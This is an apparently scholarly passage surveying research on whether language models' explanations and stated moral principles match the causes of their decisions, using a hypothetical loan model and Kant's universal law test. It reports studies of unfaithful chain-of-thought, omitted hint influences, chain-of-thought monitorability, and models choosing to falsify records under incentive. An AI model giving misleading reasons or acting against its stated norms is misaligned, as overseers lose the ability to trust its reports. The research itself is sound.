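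An explanation's failure to mention a hint does not prove that the rest of it is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, because any explanation in words must leave out most of what happens in a model's activations. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint, including a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it at least 80 per cent of the time.

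Zaman and Srivastava then had the models write many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting or metadata. So Gemma could report the professor's influence but often didn't. The experiment gives no such evidence that the models could report the influence of the other kinds of hint.

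This measure is generous. A model that mentions the hint in one explanation out of ten has about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a loan officer who asks once will usually get an explanation that leaves out the hint.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely than a later explanation to contain the reason a model acted on, because it comes before the answer and can affect it. To test whether it did, Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not mention the hint and replaced each one with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time in many set-ups, and 60 per cent of the time in one. In those cases the reasoning had contributed to the answer, even though it omitted the hint.

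An influence can therefore act through reasoning that never mentions it. Suppose the loan model associates an applicant's address with bad debts. This leads it to write a paragraph about the applicant's irregular income, and the paragraph leads it to refuse the loan. With a different address, it would have written about the applicant's savings and approved the loan. The paragraph helped cause the refusal, so it wasn't just an excuse made up afterwards. But it leaves out the address, which belongs in the operative maxim.

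A model sometimes seems to settle on its answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict a model's final answer from its activations before the reasoning began, and that pushing the activations in the direction the classifiers had found could change the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes contained false premises that supported the answer, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defend photographs they did not choose. At other times the premises were true but did not support the answer, and in many cases the reasoning had both faults.

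A model that settles on an answer early may still give correct reasons for it, just as an experienced officer may see at a glance that an applicant can't afford a loan and then write down the correct reasons. But because the answer can come before the written reasoning, the order of the text is weak evidence of what caused what. Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at reasoning without a written chain of thought.

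### Using an explanation to predict the next decision

Newer models follow planted hints less often, so hint tests reveal less about them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs no hint. If an explanation names what decided a case, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case.

The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and bank marketing. In most of the datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Each of 18 models answered a two-choice question about the first case and explained its answer. Five models then predicted each model's answer to the second case, once after seeing only the first case and its answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.

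The researchers measured the benefit of the explanation by the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of cases that the predictors got wrong without the explanation, so the NSG is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 per cent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 per cent of the time with them:

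NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

GPT-5.2's explanations therefore achieved about 35 per cent of the possible improvement in prediction. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made it worse.

Every model had a positive score overall, from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Scores varied more between subjects, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped the predictors more than the chains of thought did. This may be because the explanations were shorter, averaging 135 words against 722, and concentrated on the important features.

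Part of the shortfall arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would score only 77.8 per cent. Its explanations scored 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, although some of the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too. For example, GPT-5.2 justified its choice in a moral dilemma with a principle that it broke when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

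In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This is some evidence against deliberate concealment, because one might expect a model hiding its reasons to mislead most often when a decision depended on something like race or sex, which it has learned not to give as a reason. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words, but the results do not show whether the models had access to those judgements.

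### How much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help the predictors without revealing anything special about the model that wrote it. When the second answer was the same as the first, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the predictor. With explanations, the range was 12 to 20 per cent. Any firm defence of the first answer might have had a similar effect.

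To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with others' explanations | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
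| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that an employee was likely to leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time in the job, while Claude's cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

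Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so an outsider that had seen the case and the answer could have written most of what helped the predictors. These other models also came from different families. An explanation from a closely related model might have worked just as well as the model's own, since Song, Mahowald and Hu found that models were no more accurate about their own preferences between sentences than about those of very similar models.

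An explanation can also help someone predict a decision without naming its cause. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this point about models that explain people's choices, and it also applies to models that explain their own. Suppose the loan model decides by address and refuses applicants from a part of town where irregular incomes are common. An explanation that cites irregular income will then often help to predict its other decisions, unless the test includes enough cases in which income and address would lead to different decisions. The test is even less informative about the purpose in a maxim, because protecting the lender and protecting the borrower would lead to many of the same refusals.

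*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that models used as predictors can ignore an explanation and rely on what they already know about the task. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing predictions with and without the explanation, so prior knowledge alone can't produce a gain. But if the predictor ignores a good explanation, the explanation will still look useless.

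### Changing the thing the model complained about

When a model gives a reason for rejecting an option, researchers can remove the reason and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the candidates were possible answers, such as films. The model read a short profile of each candidate and chose one. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what was missing from that candidate's profile.

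One question was which film's director had died later. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added a sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

Rastogi repeated this with 387 questions across three models. When only one of the two sentences made a model switch, the relevant sentence did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. This suggests that the stated reason sometimes mattered, but three other models showed no clear effect. In a version with six candidates instead of four, even the irrelevant sentence caused more switches when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to the profile of a candidate the model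 had not mentioned. Some of the effect may therefore come from drawing attention to a candidate the model had already mentioned.

In about 32 per cent of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile contained the supposedly missing information. Such a reason is false but may still be faithful, because the model may have overlooked the date and rejected the film for that reason, just as a loan model that misreads "2.400" really does refuse the applicant for having a low income. Where supplying the missing fact didn't change the decision, the experiment can't show whether the model lacked access to its real reason or had access to it and gave a different one.

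In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models each classify a text, such as a film review, and then edit it as little as possible so that the model's own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. But a model could succeed by knowing what generally makes a review sound positive, without knowing anything particular about itself. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that the edits give direct access to a model's reasoning.

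They also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits then matched human opinions about the evidence more closely but changed the models' answers less often. A bank that asked its loan model to set out the main considerations first might similarly get more plausible but less faithful explanations.

### Reports that change with the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) studied models' reports about their current state rather than their reasons for a decision. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", but it only returned a message.

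After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, even though the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. For two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the drop persisted even when Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

Szeider argues that a faithful report should stay the same when only the wording around it changes. These reports changed, so they are poor evidence about how the task was going. But Szeider accepts that they may have been accurate reports of something else. The description could have changed the models' activations, much as a sugar pill can really reduce a patient's pain, and the models could have reported this change correctly. The experiment cannot rule this out, so it doesn't show that models lack access to their own states.

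The same problem could arise with reasons. A bank might add a line to its standing instructions saying that the model assesses applicants impartially. If the model then said that an applicant's address had played no part in a decision, it might be repeating that line, or the line might have reduced the effect of addresses on its decisions. The bank could find out only by changing the address on some applications and comparing the decisions with and without the line.

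### Silent causes

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that explanations alone can never show whether a model has access to an influence it leaves out. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked models why they had chosen it, and had them continue from the word "Because". Three of the four models asked cited the expert in less than 2 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. All four were small and had only 48 tokens for the explanation, so these rates may not apply to larger models with more space.

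The expert's opinion was a cause of the decision, but the explanation didn't mention it. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the opinion at all, or the opinion may have affected the explanation without appearing in it, so that a different opinion would have led to different wording. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so the omission shows that the explanation is incomplete but not why.

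Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models. In one test, copying activations from the computation behind the answer into the computation behind the explanation shifted the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194, on a scale that measures change in these predictions. When the copied activations came from a run in which the expert had favoured a different answer, the shift was 0.189. Almost the whole effect came from inserting outside activations, whatever they contained about the expert, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation draws on what caused the answer.

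In another test, Eftekharizadeh changed the activations along a direction that encoded which answer the expert had favoured. In the model with the largest effect, a direction derived in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. One model passed one of the tests, but differences in the size of the changes may explain this. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments leave the question of access open.

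Some evidence suggests that influences a model doesn't mention can still affect its wording. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers swapped activations between runs with and without a suggestion in the prompt. They found signs that the suggestion shaped how the model worded its reasoning and, in some cases, its final answer. This doesn't show that the model knows about the influence, since a headache can affect how a loan officer writes his report without his noticing.

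Herrewijnen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They state that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and they base this on an argument about how models produce text, not on an experiment. The argument is too strong, because in Lindsey's prefill experiment a model's account of its intentions depended on its earlier activations, even though the account was wrong.

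Atkinson and colleagues suggest a way to test for a closer connection. They estimate which internal components matter for a decision and which matter for the model's report about it, then measure how much the two sets overlap. In their experiments, models learned to report their behaviour accurately without being trained to, but much later in training than they learned the behaviour itself. If the overlap increased when accurate reports emerged, that would suggest the reports had begun to depend on the mechanism behind the decisions. The test also needs a control, because Eftekharizadeh's results show that some components matter for almost anything a model writes.

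Because the loan model's explanation leaves out the address, anyone applying the universal law test to it would test the wrong maxim, whatever the reason for the omission. The reason does matter to a bank that wants better explanations. If information about the address's effect reaches the computation that produces the explanation, further training might teach the model to report it. Otherwise, training could at best teach the model to guess when an address probably mattered.

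## Whether models act on the moral principles they state

An explanation that leaves out an applicant's address is incomplete, but everything in it can still be true. A model can also state a moral principle and then act against it.

### One dilemma with the sexes exchanged

A self-driving car whose brakes have failed can either continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Mayne and colleagues put this dilemma to GPT-5.2, which let the car hit the barrier. It explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving, because swerving creates a new danger for people who were not in the car's path. When the researchers swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and it had justified the first by "the principle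 of not taking active measures to cause direct harm".

The stated maxim is roughly "when equally many people will die either way, I will keep the car on course, in order not to kill anyone by intervening", and the second choice violates it. Only the sexes changed between the two cases, so any fixed rule that ignores sex would have given the same answer in both. The two choices therefore rule out a fixed policy of staying on course, protecting pedestrians, sacrificing people who cross on red, or picking the first option.

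Several other rules fit both choices, and further variations of the dilemma would tell them apart:

| Possible rule | If all eight people are men | If the men cross on green and the women are in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the women | No answer | Swerve |
| Stay on course unless that kills women | Stay | Swerve |
| Sacrifice people who cross on red, unless they are women | Swerve | Stay |
| No stable rule | Varies | Varies |

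Under the rule in the second row, the principle that GPT-5.2 stated is part of its operative maxim but omits the exception for women. Changing the numbers would show how much the exception counts, for instance whether the car would still swerve to save four women if that killed five men. GPT-5.2 also stated a separate principle, that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians. The researchers could test this separately from the principle of staying on course by putting the pedestrians straight ahead and the barrier to one side.

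Before trying any of this, Mayne and colleagues would need to repeat the original two questions, because they took only one answer to each. If a model stays on course 70 per cent of the time, whoever is in the car, the chance that it stays in the first version and swerves in the second is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. The two choices are therefore compatible with even a weak preference for the principle that GPT-5.2 stated. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models behaved alike, but Mayne and colleagues picked this example from about a thousand pairs of dilemmas as an illustration. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing arbitrarily and that choosing by sex would be discrimination. They point out that only repeated sampling could show whether its choice was in fact arbitrary.

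Other studies make a preference for sparing women plausible. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), all six models were more willing to accept violence for a greater good when the victim was a man. Most of the models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) favoured women more strongly than people do. But *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found a slight preference for saving men in every model it tested, so the result for one model is weak evidence about another. Even if further trials confirmed that GPT-5.2 spares women, they would not show why. It might treat women as more vulnerable, or it might reproduce the answers people tend to give to such dilemmas.

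### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between the reasons 13 models gave and the choices they made. The researchers collected more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life. They then used language models to sort the responses into the six stages of moral reasoning described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through obeying social rules at stage 4, to following universal principles at stage 6. About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, whereas 86 per cent of the models' responses were at stage 5 or 6.

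For most models, the reasons they gave broadly matched their choices. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models gave reasons at stages 5 and 6 while making choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Kasat and colleagues suspect that models learn to use the language of high moral principles separately from how they learn to make decisions.

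Kohlberg's scheme classifies reasons, so it is doubtful whether a choice has a stage. A man may leave the drug on the shelf because he fears prison or because he respects property. To assign a stage to the choice, the judge has to guess the maxim behind it, the same problem Kant raised with his example of the shopkeeper. Kasat and colleagues also had no human ratings to check the judges against.

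The models' average stage of moral reasoning hardly varied between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The models justified nearly everything in the same elevated style, so a model's appeal to human dignity is weak evidence of the rule behind that particular choice.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, avoided the problem of assigning stages by using each model's own judgement as the standard. The study has 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm brings some advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office. The average wait in the emergency room was 38 minutes, and the hospital will receive a bonus if the figure is below 30. The bonus would pay for three jobs, including hers. She can enter 38, adjust some records and enter 29, or ask for more time.

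The model receives each scenario in two separate conversations. In one, it reads about Dana and reasons before it answers which option she should choose. The other begins "You are Dana", and the model must answer immediately with a letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, consistently answered that Dana should enter the true figure. When told it was Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

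Reblitz-Richardson then focused on 136 scenarios in which OLMo's judgement was stable and it was at least sometimes tempted. In 19 per cent of them, it mostly took an option it had judged wrong. This rate does not apply to moral decisions in general, because Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios partly by how the model had acted. The rate was 10 per cent in versions without the incentive and 58 per cent when the instructions ordered the model to break the norm.

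The probabilities that the model gave to each option allow a finer comparison:

| | Probability of the wrong option when acting | When judging |
|---|---|---|
| With the incentive | 44% | 26% |
| Without the incentive | 28% | 16% |

The gap between acting and judging is 18 percentage points with the incentive and 12 without it. Before rounding, the incentive adds 5.4 points to the gap. Much of the rest may come from the set-up, since the model could reason before judging but not before acting. The words "You are Dana" may also lead it to portray somebody afraid of losing her job, which would be weak evidence of what it would do in its own role.

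Still, the incentive's effect is hard to dismiss as noise in the judgements. It was larger, at 7.9 points, in scenarios where OLMo gave the same judgement in all four wordings of the question. Across all scenarios, the incentive added 1.8 points for OLMo and 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS had to answer without its usual reasoning. Tulu 3 and the Llama model share pretrained weights, so whether a model acts against its judgement depends at least partly on its later training.

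People, too, normally show some gap between the values they profess and how they act. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a questionnaire about their values, then had them choose how to act in situations from Reddit. The correlation between professed values and choices was 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models. However, the situations were requests for advice, and van Duijn and colleagues report that the gap widens sharply when models act as agents with conflicting goals.

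### Whether moral choices have a consistent order

A model can fail to act on its moral principles only if it has some. An agent that weighs moral considerations should at least be able to rank them. If it judges x worse than y and y worse than z, it should judge x worse than z, a property called *transitivity*. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure of transitivity with three military targets. Bombing the first would distress civilian onlookers, bombing the second would destroy an ally's tank, and bombing the third would destroy a religious site. If a model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, its choices cannot follow from any ranking, however well it justifies each of them.

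They tested five models on seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. This gives 21 pairs, which they presented at six levels of severity and in both orders. With five models, there were 60 sets of 21 choices. For each pair they read off P(x, y), the probability that the model judged x worse than y, and compared each set with three standards:

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that passed |
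|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least weakly | P(x, y) ≥ 0.5 whenever x ranks above y | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed firmly | P(x, y) ≥ 0.9 whenever x ranks above y | 8 (13%) |
| A mixture of rankings | Conditions such as P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1 | 13 (22%) |

The last standard allows a model to draw a different ranking each time. If x is above y and y is above z in every ranking, then x must also be above z in every ranking. A model that chose between x and z by tossing a coin would therefore fail, because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is more than the limit of 1.

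The choices were far from random. Seven items can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, while 21 choices can turn out in 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways. Choosing by coin toss would therefore produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts, whereas the models produced at least a weak ranking in 60 per cent of the sets.

But reversing the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the way it failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm fell from the worst of Grok's seven wrongs to the second least bad. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. It met the weak standard in 10 of 12 sets and the firm standard in 6, but its results stayed the same after the reversal at only three of the six levels of severity.

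Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid this instability. In the averages, four of the five models had a tidy ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Reporting the average would attribute to those models a maxim they had never acted on. All five models had to answer without reasoning, so the test does not show whether reasoning would make their choices more consistent.

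Requiring a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of the answers were one of these two. Excluding them made the remaining stated preferences better predictors of the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas, raising the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model from about 0.2 to 0.7. So models do follow some of their stated priorities, but a question that allows only two answers, like the one about the car, also makes models pick one when they have no priority to report.

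### Three explanations of the gap

A model may act against its stated principle because it does not know the rule it follows, because it knows the rule but yields to pressure, or because it has no rule. A model that did not know its rule would act consistently but describe its conduct wrongly, whether or not it had anything to gain. A model that yielded to pressure would follow its principle until breaking it brought some advantage. A model with no rule would change its answer when irrelevant details changed, such as the order of the options.

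Yielding best explains the incentive-dependent part of Reblitz-Richardson's gap, which appeared in two of the five models. The transitivity test results and the many neutral answers in Mahajan and colleagues' study point more towards the absence of a stable rule. Reblitz-Richardson also had to exclude 74 of 208 scenarios from OLMo's main results because the model's judgement was unstable, and OLMo cannot have violated a principle that it did not consistently hold.

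Ignorance is the hardest explanation to establish, because someone else has to know the rule a model follows to show that the model doesn't know it. The uniform justifications reported by Kasat and colleagues are consistent with ignorance, but also with a model that has no rule. The trolley case would become good evidence of ignorance if GPT-5.2 reliably spared women in repeated trials and sincerely gave staying on course as its reason each time. For now, Plunkett and colleagues' fine-tuned models provide stronger evidence, because researchers could measure their decision weights and the models' reports of those weights were only partly accurate.

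Models that seem to yield to pressure may have had no rule to abandon. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any argument. On moral questions, the models gave up 37.1 per cent of the answers that agreed with the benchmark and 36.8 per cent of those that disagreed with it. On factual questions, they were more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good pressure from bad in moral matters. But before the pressure, only 50.3 per cent of the models' moral answers agreed with the benchmark, and guessing would give 50 per cent. If the models had no rule that distinguished the benchmark's right answers from its wrong ones, one would expect them to give up both equally often.

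Moral considerations may still influence a model that lacks a stable rule. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions in the activations of 14 models that correspond to concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty. Adding these directions to the activations shifted the models' moral outputs in predictable ways. But a model can have concepts of fairness and loyalty without having a rule for which takes priority when they conflict, and a maxim has to settle that for the circumstances it covers.

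Regular yielding can also amount to ignorance of one's own maxim. Kant called it "frailty" when somebody adopts a good maxim but finds it too weak when the time comes to follow it (*Religion*, 6:29). This describes an occasional lapse well. But if OLMo falsified records whenever a job was at stake, it would be more accurate to say that its operative maxim was to report honestly unless somebody would lose a job as a result. Its stated maxim would then be wrong about when it reports honestly, much as GPT-5.2's may be wrong in leaving out an exception for women.

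### What reasoning before acting changes

If a model knows its principle and merely fails to follow it, having it consider the stakes should bring its act closer to its judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with the two models that had shown a gap between judgement and act. Before choosing, the models either reasoned about the stakes or restated the situation without evaluating it, under the same length limit. Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo and 35 points in Llama. The two figures are not comparable, because OLMo usually reached the length limit before finishing. In OLMo, a single sentence naming the norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning.

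Reasoning reduced violations by a similar proportion when the model had no incentive to break the norm. It therefore seems to make the model follow the norm more often in general, and not just to help it resist temptation.

In nearly all of these scenarios, following the norm was also the less harmful option. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson used another 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval procedure lets an absent person suffer a loss. For example, a bank clerk might see a fraudster emptying a customer's account but need a manager's signature to stop the transfer. The agent can wait for approval, openly break the procedure and prevent the loss, or contact the manager, who will answer too late. The agent gains nothing by breaking the procedure.

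Reasoning made all three models tested less likely to prevent the loss. GPT-OSS-20B prevented it in 54 per cent of scenarios without reasoning and 25 per cent with it. Of its 44 direct switches between obeying and breaking the procedure, 42 were towards obeying. OLMo also moved towards obeying. Llama moved mainly towards contacting the manager. Its shift away from preventing the loss was only about a seventh as large as the effect of reasoning in the original scenarios, so the harm may have influenced its choices somewhat.

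In GPT-OSS, reasoning did not create a new gap between judgement and action. When the model judged the scenarios separately, also with reasoning, its judgement matched the choice it had made with reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. Its principle and actions had come to agree because both followed the written rule. Approval procedures usually exist to prevent losses, so the model's maxim included the rule's circumstances and act but not its purpose. A developer may want that from an agent whose estimates of harm are unreliable. But it also means that agreement between a model's stated norm and its conduct is no evidence that the norm is good.

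Reasoning is also less effective when the principle is broad. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) asked four models which of ten values, such as security and benevolence, they would encourage in someone seeking advice, then compared their answers with the advice they gave. Agreement was only moderate. GPT-4o scored 0.45, where 1 is perfect and random answers would score 0.30. When it reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.42. Scores also fell for Llama and Qwen but rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Checking and rewriting the finished advice improved agreement more than correcting the reasoning did.

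Unlike Reblitz-Richardson, Rakshit and colleagues did not compare reasoning with an equally long neutral task, and advice that omits a value does not necessarily go against it. But Mahajan and colleagues also had little success with broad values. When they put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions, its choices often agreed with the ranking less than before. Kim and Flanigan found that reasoning made models more responsive to the supposed opinions of experts and majorities, whether these were right or wrong. One possible explanation for all these results is that reasoning strengthens the effect of any specific guidance in the text, such as a written rule or somebody's opinion, and that a list of abstract values provides little such guidance.

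The best way to make a model act on a stated maxim may therefore be to state a specific one before the decision and have the model reason from it. The lender could have its model write "when an applicant's income is irregular, I will recommend refusal, in order to protect the lender from default" and then apply it to the case. If the recommendation follows from the maxim, the statement is true because the model has made its conduct fit it, as Anscombe's shopper does when he exchanges the margarine for butter. The lender would still have to test the model with different addresses, since it might apply the maxim more strictly in one part of town. The lender would also have to choose the maxim carefully, because a model whose reasoning returns to the written rule may refuse an applicant with irregular earnings but ample savings, whose loan would put the lender at no risk.

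## Machine versions of the universal law test and where they get their maxims

A lender that has to choose a maxim for its model could first have a program run the candidates through Kant's universal law test. Since 2006, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to automate the test. The proposals differ in their logic, in what they treat as a contradiction, and in whether a programmer, a user or a language model supplies the maxim.

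### Three readings of the test

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, Powers (2011) argued that theories like Kant's suit machines because they produce rules for action, which computers can process. He considered three accounts of how the universal law test works.

The simplest version is *mere consistency*. The machine uses ordinary logic to deduce from the facts what it may do, and it forbids any action whose maxim leads to a contradiction. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warns that this test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, the universalized maxim of Kant's lying borrower, "Everyone who is short of money makes a false promise", contains no contradiction. The machine can derive one only if it also has the information that people stop believing promises when everybody breaks them, and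 that a borrower has to be believed to get a loan. Powers suggests adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, which could presumably include such information.

*Commonsense practical reasoning* allows the machine to withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. People often reason differently. They conclude that a man should keep his promise, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that a mugger forced him to make it. Logics that permit this are called *non-monotonic*.

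On the *coherency* account, deliberation resembles belief revision, which restores consistency when new information conflicts with existing beliefs. The borrower might add "everyone may lie to get a loan" to his existing commitments and find that it conflicts with his plan to be believed. He then has to give something up, and consistency alone doesn't determine what.

These accounts describe what a machine should do with a maxim once it has one. A programmer could write the maxim into the machine, as with the lender's old rule about 2,000 euros, and the machine would act on the maxim by executing it. The accounts are less useful for a trained model, because nobody wrote its maxim.

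### Lies and jokes in a theorem prover

Singh built a working version of the test in *Automated Kantian Ethics*. Her program uses *deontic logic*, a logic of obligation and permission, in a form where O{A | B} means that A is obligatory in context B. She added the universal law test to this logic as an axiom and implemented it in the Isabelle theorem prover. Her additions are only about 100 lines of code.

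A maxim in her system consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. For an agent s, the main definitions are roughly these:

- *Willing:* s wills the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, s does A.
- *Effectiveness:* the maxim is effective for s if, in every possible world, G comes about exactly when s wills the maxim.
- *Universalizability:* the maxim is not universalizable if it is no longer effective for s when everyone wills it.

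The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. A maxim is well formed if its circumstances don't already imply the act or the goal. This excludes "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh found that the logic becomes inconsistent if the axiom also covers such maxims.

Singh tried the program on an old objection to Kant, that his ban on lying would also cover jokes. Liars and jokers both knowingly say something false, but only liars need somebody to believe it. She added the assumption that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program then proved that joking is permissible and that lying is prohibited, since a lie that nobody believes can't achieve its goal.

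The two verdicts depend entirely on the goal, G, but the definition of willing does not include G. Anyone who wills a maxim in Singh's sense therefore also wills every other maxim with the same circumstances and act, whatever its goal. If a man tells his neighbour a false story, the program can't infer from his conduct whether he is lying or joking, so the user decides this by entering one goal or the other.

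Singh also applied the program to the case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Following Korsgaard, she assumes that the murderer has to conceal his intentions, so a householder who lies to him is lying to a liar. The program classifies this lie as permissible. Singh supplied several assumptions about what the murderer would believe, but she notes that the proof does not use them because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The verdict therefore shows only that the assumptions do not rule out the lie. With more background knowledge, the program might have classified it as forbidden.

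Singh wrote eight tests to check whether her version was faithful to Kant. They require, for example, that obligations never contradict one another and that the program can prohibit natural acts such as killing as well as acts that depend on conventions. Her version passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and the logic without added axioms passed none. These tests assess the theory, so a program could pass all of them while evaluating a maxim that the agent has never acted on.

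Singh acknowledges that the program isn't ready for use, partly because it can't produce its own maxims. It would need an "input parser" to translate real situations into its notation. In her example, a military drone could bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The parser would have to turn this into a maxim, for instance that in wartime the drone will bomb the factory, despite the hospital, so that the war ends sooner. She suggests that machine learning might help decide which circumstances are morally relevant.

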